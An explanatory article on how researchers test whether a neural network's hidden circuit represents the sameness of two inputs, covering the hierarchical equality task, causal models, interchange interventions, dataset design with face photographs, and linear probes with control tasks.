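# Testing whether a neural network's hidden circuit represents sameness of two inputs

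## The question and the example of two faces

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by. The procedure starts with random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. The trained network may do its task very well even though nobody, including the people who trained it, can say what steps lead from input to output. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for those steps by recording and altering the values the network computes between input and output.

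Whether a network represents sameness is a small, well-studied question. Suppose a network answers questions about two faces, and the right answer depends on whether their expressions match. Some part of the network may compute "same expression" or "different expression" and pass that result on. The network may instead reach the right answers through other arithmetic that never produces such a result. Both kinds of network can give the same answers, so the answers alone don't show which kind it is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses this problem through one example that is simple enough to work out by hand.

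### Two shapes and two faces

The task shows two shapes and then two faces. The question is whether both pairs have the same relation, which can be either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, because both pairs match. It is also yes for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling face and a frowning face, because both pairs differ. The answer is no for two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning face, and for a diamond and a square followed by two smiling faces.

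This is the hierarchical equality task. The name fits because the task asks whether two equalities have the same truth value. If the four items are w, x, y and z, the answer is the truth value of (w = x) = (y = z). With two possible shapes and two possible expressions, there are sixteen inputs, four of each kind, and the answer is yes for half of them. Anyone who looked only at the shapes, or only at the faces, would be right half the time.

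### What happens inside a network

The network receives its input as a list of numbers, with 1 standing for a smile and 0 for a frown. The network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes on a result, very often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a given input.

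Geiger, Harding and Icard include a tiny network that they built by hand, with four units in its first hidden layer. Two of the four deal with the faces. If x₃ and x₄ are the numbers for the two expressions, these units compute

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  and  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

A smile followed by a frown gives activations of 1 and 0, and a frown followed by a smile gives 0 and 1. Two smiles or two frowns give 0 and 0. The two activations are therefore equal exactly when the expressions match, and the later layers receive this information instead of the expressions themselves. Trained networks, however, usually spread such a result over many units that also have other functions.

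A circuit is a part of a network (some units and the connections between them) that carries out one identifiable piece of the computation. The two face units and their incoming connections form a circuit for comparing expressions. The circuit is called hidden because its result never appears in the output, which is only a yes or a no.

In an intervention, an experimenter sets some activations to chosen values while the network is running and lets everything after them compute as usual. For example, when the hand-built network is given a smile and a frown, h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0. If the experimenter then overwrites h₃ with 0, the input still contains two different expressions, but the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from a matching pair. Neuroscientists can seldom intervene so precisely in a brain, but in an artificial network an experimenter can read and overwrite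 any activation, limited mostly by computing time.

### The hypothesis as a small causal model

To test whether a network computes sameness of expression, one first needs an exact statement of what it would be to do so. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a causal model: a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Theirs has seven variables, all of which take the value 0 or 1. A1 and A2 are the two shapes (1 for a diamond, 0 for a square). A3 and A4 are the two expressions. The other three follow from these:

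- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, and otherwise 0 (are the shapes the same?)
- B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and otherwise 0 (are the expressions the same?)
- C is 1 if B1 = B2, and otherwise 0 (the answer, with 1 for yes)

Every step in the model applies the same rule, which is to output 1 when both inputs are equal. Engineers call a component that follows this rule an XNOR gate. Together, the steps form the high-level model, called high-level because it leaves out units and weights and keeps only the steps that the hypothesis is about. Other models give the same sixteen answers without containing B2, so this model is one hypothesis among several.

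With two diamonds and two smiles, all four inputs are 1, so B1 and B2 are both 1. Since they are equal, C is 1, and the answer is yes.

We now force B2 to 0 by replacing its rule with the constant 0, so that A3 and A4 no longer affect it. We leave the other rules and the picture alone, so both faces are still smiling and B1 is still 1. C now compares 1 with 0 and comes out as 0, so the answer is no. That is wrong for this picture, but it would have been right if the expressions had differed.

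The same intervention can also change the answer from no to yes. With a diamond, a square and two smiles, B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and the answer is no. Forcing B2 to 0 makes the answer yes. The full pattern is as follows.

| Shapes | Faces | B1 | B2 | Answer | Answer after B2 is forced to its other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| different | different | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
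| same | different | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| different | same | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

The last column gives the model a testable prediction. If some hidden activity plays the part of B2, forcing it up must move the answer towards yes for some shapes and towards no for others, and forcing it down must do the reverse. If the activity merely nudged the network towards yes, forcing it up or down would move the answer in one fixed direction, whatever the shapes were.

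### Why sameness is a hard case

A unit that responds to smiles needs to see only one face, but sameness is a property of the pair. If smiles and frowns are equally common and the two faces' expressions are independent, seeing either face alone leaves the chance of a match at exactly one half.

The two matching pairs, smile-smile and frown-frown, must both lead to B2 = 1, but their inputs, (1, 1) and (0, 0), differ in both numbers. Each is closer to the mismatched pair (1, 0) than to the other matching pair, so a system that grouped inputs by resemblance would group them wrongly.

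No single weighted sum can separate matching faces from mismatched ones. Suppose that w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b were positive for matching faces and negative for the rest. The two matching cases require b > 0 and w₃ + w₄ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₃ + w₄ + 2b > 0. The two mismatched cases require w₃ + b < 0 and w₄ + b < 0, and adding these gives w₃ + w₄ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first result. Any network of the kind described here that compares the faces therefore needs some intermediate step, such as h₃ and h₄ in the hand-built network. This does not show that a network trained on the whole task contains a separate result for the faces, because many other methods remain possible.

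### The psychology behind the task

Psychologists used tasks of this kind long before anyone looked for the answer inside a network. In *The codes of man and beasts*, Premack (1983) studied what language training does for chimpanzees. Premack argued that placing items in space needs only an image-like code, but judging relations between relations needs a more abstract one. He also argued that language training cannot instil the abstract code, though it may help a species that already has it.

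Most experiments on sameness with animals and children use a choice task called relational match-to-sample. The participant sees a sample pair, say two yellow stars, and picks which of two other pairs goes with it: two blue squares, or a green triangle with an orange circle. The right choice is the squares, although they share neither colour nor shape with the stars.

Chimpanzees do not make such matches unaided, according to *Sameness Versus Difference*, a later account of this research. They succeed on their first problem after learning to place one plastic "word" between two oranges and another between a banana and an apple. Other kinds of training also work. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that other primates and pigeons have not shown success. But Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* that crows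 have passed after training on simpler matching tasks, so apes differ less clearly from other animals than those failures suggest.

Children's performance depends a lot on the version of the task. In *Language Helps Children Succeed On A Classic Analogy Task*, Christie and Gentner (2014) found that children under four fail the choice task, even with initial feedback, but that certain experience with words and symbols helps. In *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, Zhu (2025) used a harder version, in which two different-looking cats are matched with two different-looking frogs. Four-year-olds scored 52 per cent, where chance was 50. Another group of four-year-olds, whose training included the animals' names, scored 76 per cent on the test trials, but three-year-olds given the same help stayed at chance.

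Yet much younger children do better when the task involves a toy. In *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, Carstensen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed South Korean toddlers of 18 to 30 months a box that played music only for certain pairs of blocks. When matching pairs triggered the music, 28 of 41 toddlers chose a new matching pair. When mismatched pairs triggered it, 25 of 50 chose correctly, which is chance level. The first result is modest evidence on its own, but it agrees with earlier findings from the United States and China. A child who fails one version of the task may still have some grasp of "same".

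### The dispute over symbols

One long-standing view is that a successful child or chimpanzee has a symbol that the others lack, a discrete internal item that stands for "same" in the way the word does, whatever the two things are. The psychologist Gary Marcus applied this view to neural networks in 2001, arguing that ordinary networks, which have no built-in symbolic operations, cannot learn even simple identity in a way that carries over to new items.

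Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues tested this by training networks on one set of items and testing them on another set with no items in common. They agree with Marcus about networks in which each input number stands for one definite item or property. But when they gave each item an arbitrary list of numbers instead, ordinary networks learned the hierarchical task, which refutes the claim that such networks cannot learn it. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples to reach its best performance, far more than people see in comparable experiments, so this is not a model of how a child learns.

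They also object to inferring symbols from success on the task. Bees can learn to respond to sameness, and newborn infants are sensitive to it. If success implies symbols, bees have them too, and the theory can no longer explain why some versions of the task are so much harder than others.

None of this shows what a successful network does inside. Training may have produced something that works like B2, so that the network follows the symbolic procedure without anyone having built it in, or it may have produced a different method. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a network that solves the task perfectly computes w = x and y = z as intermediate values. Behaviour alone could not have answered this, because the question is about particular hidden activity.

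### Three conditions for representing sameness

In machine learning, "representation" often just means hidden activity. Every hidden layer is a representation in that sense, so there is nothing to test. A stronger sense comes from the philosophy of cognitive science, where saying that something inside a system represents a property helps explain what the system does. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions for this stronger sense, and Geiger, Harding and Icard apply them to the two faces. Let R be some part of the hidden activity and P the property that the two faces show the same expression.

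- Information: R bears information about P.
- Use: the network uses the information that R bears about P to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for R to misrepresent P, for instance by being in its "same" state when the expressions differ.

B2 in the high-level model meets all the conditions. Its value correlates perfectly with P when the model runs normally, and C depends on it. Forcing B2 to 0 while both faces smile gives it the wrong value, which makes the answer wrong. Testing each condition in a trained network requires an experiment.

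The test for information is a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell matching from mismatched faces using only the hidden activity. It succeeds only if the activity carries information about the difference. But later parts of the network may not depend on that information, so testing the condition of use requires interventions. Harding proposes reducing the information about P while leaving the activity otherwise unchanged, and checking whether performance drops. Another intervention is to copy R from a run with matching faces into a run with mismatched ones, and check whether the answer changes as predicted in the last column of the table.

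Such a swap also provides evidence about misrepresentation, because it deliberately puts R into the wrong state. The network's own mistakes provide further evidence. If two different faces put R into its "same" state, and the network then answers as if the faces matched, it is natural to say that R has misrepresented them.

Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. The misrepresentation condition is the most disputed. Harding includes it because engineers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes, and misrepresentation is one way to fail. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends conditions close to information and use but omits misrepresentation, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something does not by itself explain success or failure. On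 that view, a good probe result and a good swap result would provide most of the evidence needed to show that R represents sameness. Harding's view also requires an account of what it would mean for R to misrepresent the faces.

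## State the hypothesis, its rivals and the input pairs that separate them

The high-level model with B1 and B2 gets all sixteen answers right, but so do other models that work differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit with the same inputs and the same answers. Its first intermediate variable, D1, is 1 when the shapes match, like B1. Its second, D2, computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable in this circuit represents whether the two expressions match, and D1 has no effect on the output.

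No step in the circuit computes whether the expressions match, yet anyone who could read both D1 and D2 could tell, because the expressions match exactly when D1 = D2. For two diamonds with a smile and a frown, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0 (the answer is no), so the expressions differ.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues consider two more models that solve the task perfectly, each with a single intermediate variable. In one, the variable records whether the first pair matches, and the final step does everything else. In the other, the variable records only the identity of the first item, and the final step makes all the comparisons.

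Showing these models more inputs can't decide between them, because the task has only sixteen and the models agree on all of them. With photographs, the possible inputs are endless, so a tester may never happen to show the ones on which two procedures disagree. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pictures of three coloured digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new pictures of the same sort. But when the experimenters edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels on 26 per cent of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that more data of the original kind can't settle such a question if it never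 includes the cases that would settle it.

An experiment on faces has to use well-chosen photographs to check whether the network is comparing expressions or something else. If it is comparing expressions, it may do so by any of several internal routes, and only interventions on its hidden activity will show which.

### What the hidden site might hold

Let the site be the part of the hidden activity under test. The hypothesis is that it holds B2, the sameness of the two expressions. It might instead hold:

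- the final answer C, as D2 does in the second circuit
- the expression of the first face only
- both expressions, stored side by side for later layers to compare
- nothing that the network uses, which is the position of D1

The test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activity at the site. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input, the base, while replacing the activity at the site with the recorded activity.

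The base always shows matching shapes and two smiles, so the answer without intervention is yes. The table gives the answer each hypothesis about the site predicts after the swap.

| What the site holds | Source 1: different shapes, smile-smile | Source 2: matching shapes, frown-frown | Source 3: matching shapes, smile-frown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sameness of expression (B2) | yes | yes | no |
| Final answer (C) | no | yes | no |
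| First expression only | yes | no | yes |
| Both expressions | yes | yes | no |
| Nothing the network uses | yes | yes | yes |

**Sameness of expression.** The swap doesn't change the base's shapes, so B1 stays at 1. The expressions match in sources 1 and 2, so the copied value of B2 is 1, C compares 1 with 1, and the answer is yes. The expressions differ in source 3, so B2 becomes 0 and the answer becomes no.

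If the circuit represents the **final answer**, the network will now give the answer that was right for the source. That answer is no for source 1, where only the expressions match; yes for source 2, where both the shapes and the expressions match; and no for source 3, where only the shapes match.

If the circuit represents only the first expression, the network compares the copied expression with the base's second face, which is a smile. Sources 1 and 3 both supply a smile, so the network answers yes, even though the two faces in source 3 differ. Source 2 supplies a frown, so the network answers no.

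**Both expressions.** The later layers check whether the two copied expressions match. This gives the same row as B2 for any base and any source, because copying both expressions always copies the relation between them. Only swapping part of the site could distinguish these two accounts.

**Nothing the network uses.** The base's answer stands, so it is yes each time.

Source 1 is the easiest to leave out but the most important to keep, because it alone separates sameness from the final answer. Without it, a site near the output that held the finished answer would pass as a sameness signal. Source 1 also reveals when a site is too large. If the experimenter copies a whole hidden layer, everything after it depends only on the source, so the network gives the source's answer. A "no" on source 1 may therefore mean that the site is too late in the network or includes too much.

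The three sources can also reveal two other rivals. A site that held only the second expression would give yes, no, no, because the network would compare the base's first expression, a smile, with the sources' second expressions, which are a smile, a frown and a frown. A site that held whether the shapes were the same would give no, yes, yes.

### Choosing swaps and checking the list

Khanzadeh and colleagues keep a list of candidate models, choose an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, remove those that predicted the wrong result, and repeat until no permitted intervention separates the survivors. For the four distinct rows of the table, source 3 is the best first swap. If the result is no, the site holds either sameness (perhaps as two stored expressions) or the final answer, and source 1 decides between them. If it is yes, the site holds either the first expression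 or nothing useful, and source 2 decides. Two swaps are enough, and no method can guarantee fewer, since one yes-or-no result can't distinguish four possibilities. Adding the two further rivals makes six distinct rows, which require three swaps in the worst case.

This count assumes that the network behaves as consistently as the model. A trained network may respond differently to different photographs of the same kind, so an experimenter needs many pairs for every source and may as well use all three.

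The more serious limit is that elimination can only choose among the listed candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues guarantee their result only if the true model is one of them. In some of their tests, the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and the procedure could then certify a wrong conclusion without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69 per cent of these faulty certificates. For faces, it also makes sense to try some random combinations of base and source after the planned swaps, and check whether the surviving hypothesis still predicts the answers.

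Some of those bases should show two different shapes. With the base in the table, a site that only pushed the network towards "no" whenever the source's expressions differed would produce yes, yes, no, just as a site representing sameness would. With a base of different shapes and two smiles, copying B2 from source 3 should change the answer from no to yes. A site that only pushes towards "no" can't cause that change.

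### Building pairs of faces

In the worked example, the network receives a 1 for a smile and a 0 for a frown. Geiger, Harding and Icard stipulate that these inputs represent expressions, which is reasonable for their purpose. To compare expressions, a network that receives photographs must first work out each one, so A3 and A4 become hidden values too. Such a network also has many more ways to get the answer without computing A3 and A4.

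A non-exhaustive search found no published study that ran the full test on photographs of faces, so the design below is based on the logic of the test, not on an established procedure. In their experiments, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues counted two items as the same only if they were identical, and they describe the extension to two different images of one thing as an unsolved problem.

Each matching pair should show the same expression on two different people. If matching pairs were one photograph shown twice, the network could get every answer right by checking whether the pixels are equal. Two photographs of one person smiling would still share a face, and probably a haircut and background, so the network could compare those instead of the expressions.

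That rule creates a new shortcut if it applies only to the matching pairs. Suppose each mismatched pair shows one person smiling and then frowning. The network can then output "same expression" whenever the faces belong to two different people. The simplest fix is to use two different people in every pair. If 20 people each provide one smile and one frown, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose a first and a second person, and each choice allows four combinations of expressions. This gives 1,520 pairs, of which 760 match. Every person appears equally often with each expression, in each position, and in matching and mismatched pairs.

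Lighting and pose need the same treatment. If a photographer took all the smiles in the morning and all the frowns in the afternoon, matching expressions would also share lighting, and a network could succeed by comparing brightness. It helps to photograph every expression under every kind of lighting, but the two faces should also share lighting as often in matching pairs as in mismatched ones.

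Overall similarity between the images is harder to control, because some of it comes from the expressions themselves. Two broad smiles, for example, each show a bright patch of teeth. Including closed-mouth smiles and open-mouth frowns weakens that cue. A quick check is to measure the pixel distance between the two faces in each pair and find the cut-off that best separates matching from mismatched pairs. If this rule does much better than 50 per cent, a network could do equally well without recognising any expression. The experimenter can replace pairs until the rule's accuracy falls to about chance, then repeat the check with a better measure of similarity, such as the distance between the hidden activity that the two faces produce in an untrained network.

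The base and the source should also show different people. Source 1 has the same expressions as the base. If it also used the same photographs, copying activity that depends only on the faces would change nothing, and the prediction of "yes" would come true whatever the site held about the faces. With new people, the prediction tests whether the site's effect depends on who is smiling.

### Graded and ambiguous expressions

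The high-level model gives each expression one of two values, but real expressions vary by degree and observers draw the line in different places. *Artificial neural networks model face processing in autism*, from MIT News, describes an experiment that used software-made faces ranging from fearful to happy. Autistic adults and a comparison group quickly judged whether each face looked happy, and faces had to be happier before the autistic adults called them happy. Kohitij Kar, a research scientist at MIT, trained a neural network on the same task and found that it behaved more like the comparison group. For a face near the middle of the range, the right label depends on whose judgement is used, and so does the right answer for any pair that includes that face.

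Graded faces also show that "same expression" can mean either the same category or a similar degree of happiness. Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and that people call a face happy above 0.5. A network that compares categories will call faces at 0.45 and 0.55 different and faces at 0.55 and 0.95 the same. A network that measures closeness may do the opposite, because the first two faces are only 0.1 apart and the second two are 0.4 apart. If the experiment uses only full smiles and full frowns, both networks give the same answers, so closeness is another rival that the three sources in the table can't rule out.

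It is also a likely rival. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues work out by hand how a network with one hidden layer can recognise equal items x and y, each a list of numbers. It answers "same" when

|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ| < t

for some small threshold t. They prove, moreover, that such a network can't be perfect if "same" has to win outright and not by a tie. The network's output scores change continuously with its input. If "same" wins when an item appears with itself, it must still win when the second item differs by a small enough amount. A smaller threshold narrows this margin of error without removing it.

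The main test should therefore use clear expressions on which human judges agree. A separate set should contain graded faces, so that the experimenter can vary the happiness of each face in small steps and see whether the network's answers change at a category boundary or at a certain distance between the faces. If the answers depend on distance, the network is not computing the property that B2 stands for, and the experimenter should reword the hypothesis before looking for B2.

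### Balancing the classes

A network can score well without comparing the faces, even when yes and no are equally often the right answer. Suppose an experimenter draws each face's expression at random from six, so the expressions match one time in six, while the shapes match half the time. The right answer is yes on half the trials, but a network that ignores the faces and answers yes when the shapes differ and no otherwise will be right five times out of six.

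Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues avoid this by dividing both the training and the test data equally among four kinds of input: same-same, different-different, same-different and different-same. Neither pair on its own then predicts the answer. With several expressions, each should also occur equally often in matching and mismatched pairs. If fear appeared only in mismatched pairs, a single fearful face would be enough to predict a mismatch.

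### Testing on new people and new expressions

Some people should appear only in the test set, because a network that has memorised particular photographs will fail on them. Passing this test doesn't show that the network has learnt sameness in general. Two expressions give only four combinations, so a network could treat smile-smile and frown-frown as two separate patterns that call for the same response, and it would still do well with any number of new people.

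Holding out whole expressions is a stricter test. The network might train on smiles, frowns and surprise, then be tested on pairs made from fear and disgust. If it succeeded, that would be good evidence that it can compare expressions it has never compared before. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network may compare well but be unable to tell fear from disgust. Testing separately whether it can tell the new expressions apart when shown one at a time would help to explain a failure.

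The predictions in the table come before any swap and assume that the network gives the same answers as the high-level model when nobody intervenes. If it is already wrong about the base or the source, an unexpected answer after the swap is weak evidence about the site. A network that is right 90 per cent of the time will be right about both members of a random base-source pair only 81 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained their network on 1.92 million generated examples and examined its internals only after it had reached 100 per cent accuracy on both the training data and unseen items.

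A network trained on photographs may never reach 100 per cent accuracy, in which case the experimenter can restrict the swaps to inputs that the network gets right and report how many that excludes. The experimenter should also report accuracy for each of the four kinds of input, because a network that was perfect on three of them and scored 40 per cent on the fourth would still average 85 per cent without having learnt the task.

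### Evidence that networks learn equality

The main evidence that networks can do more than memorise pairs comes from experiments that Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues published in *Psychological Review* in 2023. The simplest experiment used single pairs of items, where each item was a random list of numbers. Half the training pairs contained the same item twice, half contained two different items, and no pair occurred more than once. The test used 500 new examples, again half of each kind.

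On this simple task, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units beat chance almost immediately and became nearly perfect after more than 1,000 examples. It learnt faster when the experimenters first gave the lists of numbers some structure by training them to encode properties comparable to "is blue" or "has four sides". The results are averages over 20 runs with the best settings from a wide search, so they show what such networks can achieve, and a typical one may do worse.

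Networks with a separate input number for each item fail on new items because a new item's number was always 0 during training. The weights attached to that number still have their random starting values, so the network's answer is unpredictable. Random lists avoid this problem because every input number varies during training. Photographs avoid it too, at least at the level of pixels.

A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples to learn the hierarchical task, while a network with two needed more than 20,000. With structured items, the two-layer network needed more than 10,000. The experimenters had expected a second layer to help because it lets the network classify each pair first and then compare the results. The improvement from the second layer fits that explanation, but a larger network might learn faster for other reasons.

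Another experiment built the decomposition in by training a network on simple equality and then using the same weights three times: on the first pair, on the second pair, and on the two resulting lists of hidden activations. The network beat chance on the hierarchical task before any training on it, which is impressive because it had never had to compare the results of two comparisons. It was nearly perfect within 2,000 further examples. Because the experimenters arranged the three steps by hand, the result shows that the steps are sufficient, but not whether an ordinary network finds them. Different-different inputs remained the hardest kind, which is a good reason to check each kind separately.

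Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which processes items one after another, to produce sequences of the form ABA. They trained it only on correct sequences made from 20 items. It soon became nearly perfect on those items, but needed tens of thousands of training examples to succeed with new ones. A tester who used only the familiar items would have concluded far too early that the network had learned the general pattern.

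Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied what makes a network learn sameness in a general way. They trained networks with one hidden layer to judge whether two items were the same, and varied how much the hidden activity changed during training. They call training "rich" when this activity changes a lot and "lazy" when it stays close to its random starting point. They trained each network on a limited set of items and tested it on new ones.

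Richly trained networks needed far fewer different items to learn the task than lazily trained networks did, and the length of the lists of numbers had little effect on how many they needed. Lazily trained networks needed more items as the lists got longer. In the worst case, according to the theory, doubling the length quadruples the number of items required.

Tong and Pehlevan explain the difference with a solution that needs only four hidden units. Let s and s′ be the sums of the numbers in the two items. The network computes

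f = |s + s′| − ρ|s − s′|

and answers "same" if f is positive. For two equal items the second term vanishes, which leaves 2|s|, a positive number. For two different random items, f is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ. That is only 50 per cent when ρ = 1, but about 94 per cent when ρ = 10 and over 99 per cent when ρ = 100. The units behind the first term give both items weights of the same sign, and those behind the second give them opposite signs. Tong and Pehlevan found this pattern in the weights of a richly trained network, and only a weak trace of it in a lazily trained one.

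These networks judged one pair of abstract items, not two pairs, although Tong and Pehlevan report that rich training also helped on image tasks. The lazy networks are more instructive for anyone looking for B2 because, given enough training items, they too answer correctly about items they have never seen, but their hidden layer does not develop activity specific to sameness. A network may therefore judge held-out faces correctly without having a sameness signal, so passing that test is a reason to start looking for one.

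## Read sameness from the hidden layer with a probe

The cheapest way to start looking for a sameness signal is to train a probe (a small classifier) on activity that the experimenter has saved from one hidden layer for many pictures. The network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activations,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

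and answers "same" if the score is positive. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the probe's errors on labelled examples.

### What to record and how to divide the pictures

The recorded activity has to come from a part of the network that both faces can influence. Many image models cut a picture into patches and keep separate activity for each patch, so in an early layer the activity for one face may contain nothing about the other. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (*Beyond the Doors of Perception*, 2024) studied such models on pairs of coloured shapes. They recorded the patches of both shapes together, trained a separate probe for each layer, and tested each probe on images not used to train it.

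The probe's pictures need the same balance of the four kinds of input as the network's pictures. If the shapes always matched, the right answer would be yes exactly when the expressions matched, and a probe could score 100 per cent by reading the network's final answer.

The probe also needs its own split of people into training and test groups. Of the 20 people in the design above, 14 might go to training and 6 to testing. That gives 14 × 13 × 4 = 728 training pairs and 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 test pairs, and the experimenter discards the 672 pairs that mix the two groups. Because 120 pairs made from six people are less informative than 120 unrelated pairs, it makes sense to repeat the split several times and report how much the accuracy varies.

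Splitting the training and test sets by expression requires more than two expressions, because a test set with only one would contain no mismatched pairs. With six, the probe can be trained on pairs made from four and tested on pairs made from the other two. Success on the test pairs would suggest that the layer represents sameness in a similar way across expressions.

Guessing scores 50 per cent if half the pairs match, but a probe that always outputs "different" scores 83 per cent if only one pair in six matches.

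### The 75 per cent limit

Suppose first that the probe reads the raw codes, 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. No weighted sum separates matching from mismatched faces, so the probe gets at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 per cent. For example, a probe that answers "same" when x₃ + x₄ is greater than 1.5 reaches this limit by detecting only two smiles, and is wrong only when both faces frown. A score of 75 per cent is therefore no evidence of a partial sameness signal, and the experimenter should report the accuracy for each combination separately.

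A trained probe may not reach the limit. When the four combinations are equally common, logistic regression, the usual training method, converges to weights of zero and scores 50 per cent.

The limit also applies to photographs, as long as the network has not yet combined the two faces. In such a layer, any linear score is a contribution from the first photograph plus a contribution from the second. Take two people who each provide a smile and a frown, and keep the shapes fixed. Then

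score(smile, smile) + score(frown, frown) = score(smile, frown) + score(frown, smile),

because each side adds up the same four contributions. A perfect probe would need two positive scores on the left and none on the right, which is impossible. It must get at least one of the four pairs wrong, and this is true for every choice of two people. However well the layer describes each face, a linear probe can't exceed 75 per cent. The limit stays the same with more expressions, provided that half the pairs match and every combination of each kind is equally common.

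Now let the probe read h₃ and h₄, the two face units of the hand-built network, which compute the one-sided differences between the expressions.

| Faces | h₃ | h₄ | h₃ + h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| smile, smile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| frown, frown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| smile, frown | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| frown, smile | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum h₃ + h₄ is 0 when the expressions match and 1 when they differ, so a probe with the score 0.5 − h₃ − h₄ is always right. A probe that used only one of these units would be right 75 per cent of the time, because each unit responds to only one of the two mismatches.

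A rise from 75 per cent in one layer to nearly 100 in a later one is therefore evidence that the network has done some of the comparing in between. But some of that rise may have nothing to do with training. A wide layer with random weights usually spreads out the four combinations of raw codes enough for a linear probe to separate them into any two groups. The experimenter should train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and attribute only the difference in accuracy to training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports several studies in which probes decoded significant information even from random networks.

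### When the probe does the comparing

A non-linear probe has a hidden layer of its own, so it can compute h₃ and h₄ and would score 100 per cent on the raw codes, before the network has processed them. It can also compute sameness from later layers of a network that does not. The second circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard never compares the expressions, but a non-linear probe that reads both D1 (whether the shapes match) and D2 (the final answer) can always determine whether the expressions match, by computing whether D1 and D2 are equal. A linear probe cannot compute that equality, so it stops at 75 per cent.

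The general problem, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, is that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from hidden activity that preserves everything in the input. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the related point that in a network without randomness, the input fixes all later activity, so researchers can study how the network organises information but not whether it has gained any.

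Some researchers nevertheless prefer complex probes. Belinkov describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activity contains. That may be right, but the photographs already contain the information needed to tell whether the expressions match. We want to know whether the network has compared them, and a linear probe is useful for this because it can't do the comparison itself.

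### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a linear probe can score well by memorising its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word had a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

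| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes were about equally accurate, but the non-linear one could memorise more. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that memorising is easier from the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

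This control doesn't transfer directly to two expressions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to pairs of phrases by giving each distinct pair a random label. Where there were only a few distinct pairs, selectivity fell to nearly zero because the probe could memorise them all. Two expressions make only four pairs, and there are sixteen ways to label those pairs "same" or "different". A linear probe on the raw codes can learn fourteen of these labellings perfectly, all except sameness and its opposite, so the control would be easier than the real task.

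A more useful test would be whether the probe recognises people. The experimenter could take several photographs of each person, give every pair of people a random label that stays the same whatever their expressions, and train and test the probe on different photographs of the same pairs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for a language model, with random labels that depend only on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. Memorising faces can't help the probe when the test people are all new, so splitting the data by person already removes much of the need for this control.

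*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task is a poor stand-in for a real language task because its best solution is pure memorisation. It instead proposes comparing the information in the activity before and after a fixed alteration, although Belinkov cites later work that found this criterion almost equivalent to the control-task one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes also scoring the effort a probe needs, along with its accuracy, so that a probe that succeeds only by being complicated scores worse.

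The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends using the simplest adequate probe, reporting control tasks, and repeating the analysis with different random starts and data splits. It also recommends reporting accuracy at every layer, not only the peak, and following up with an intervention.

### Readable information and used information

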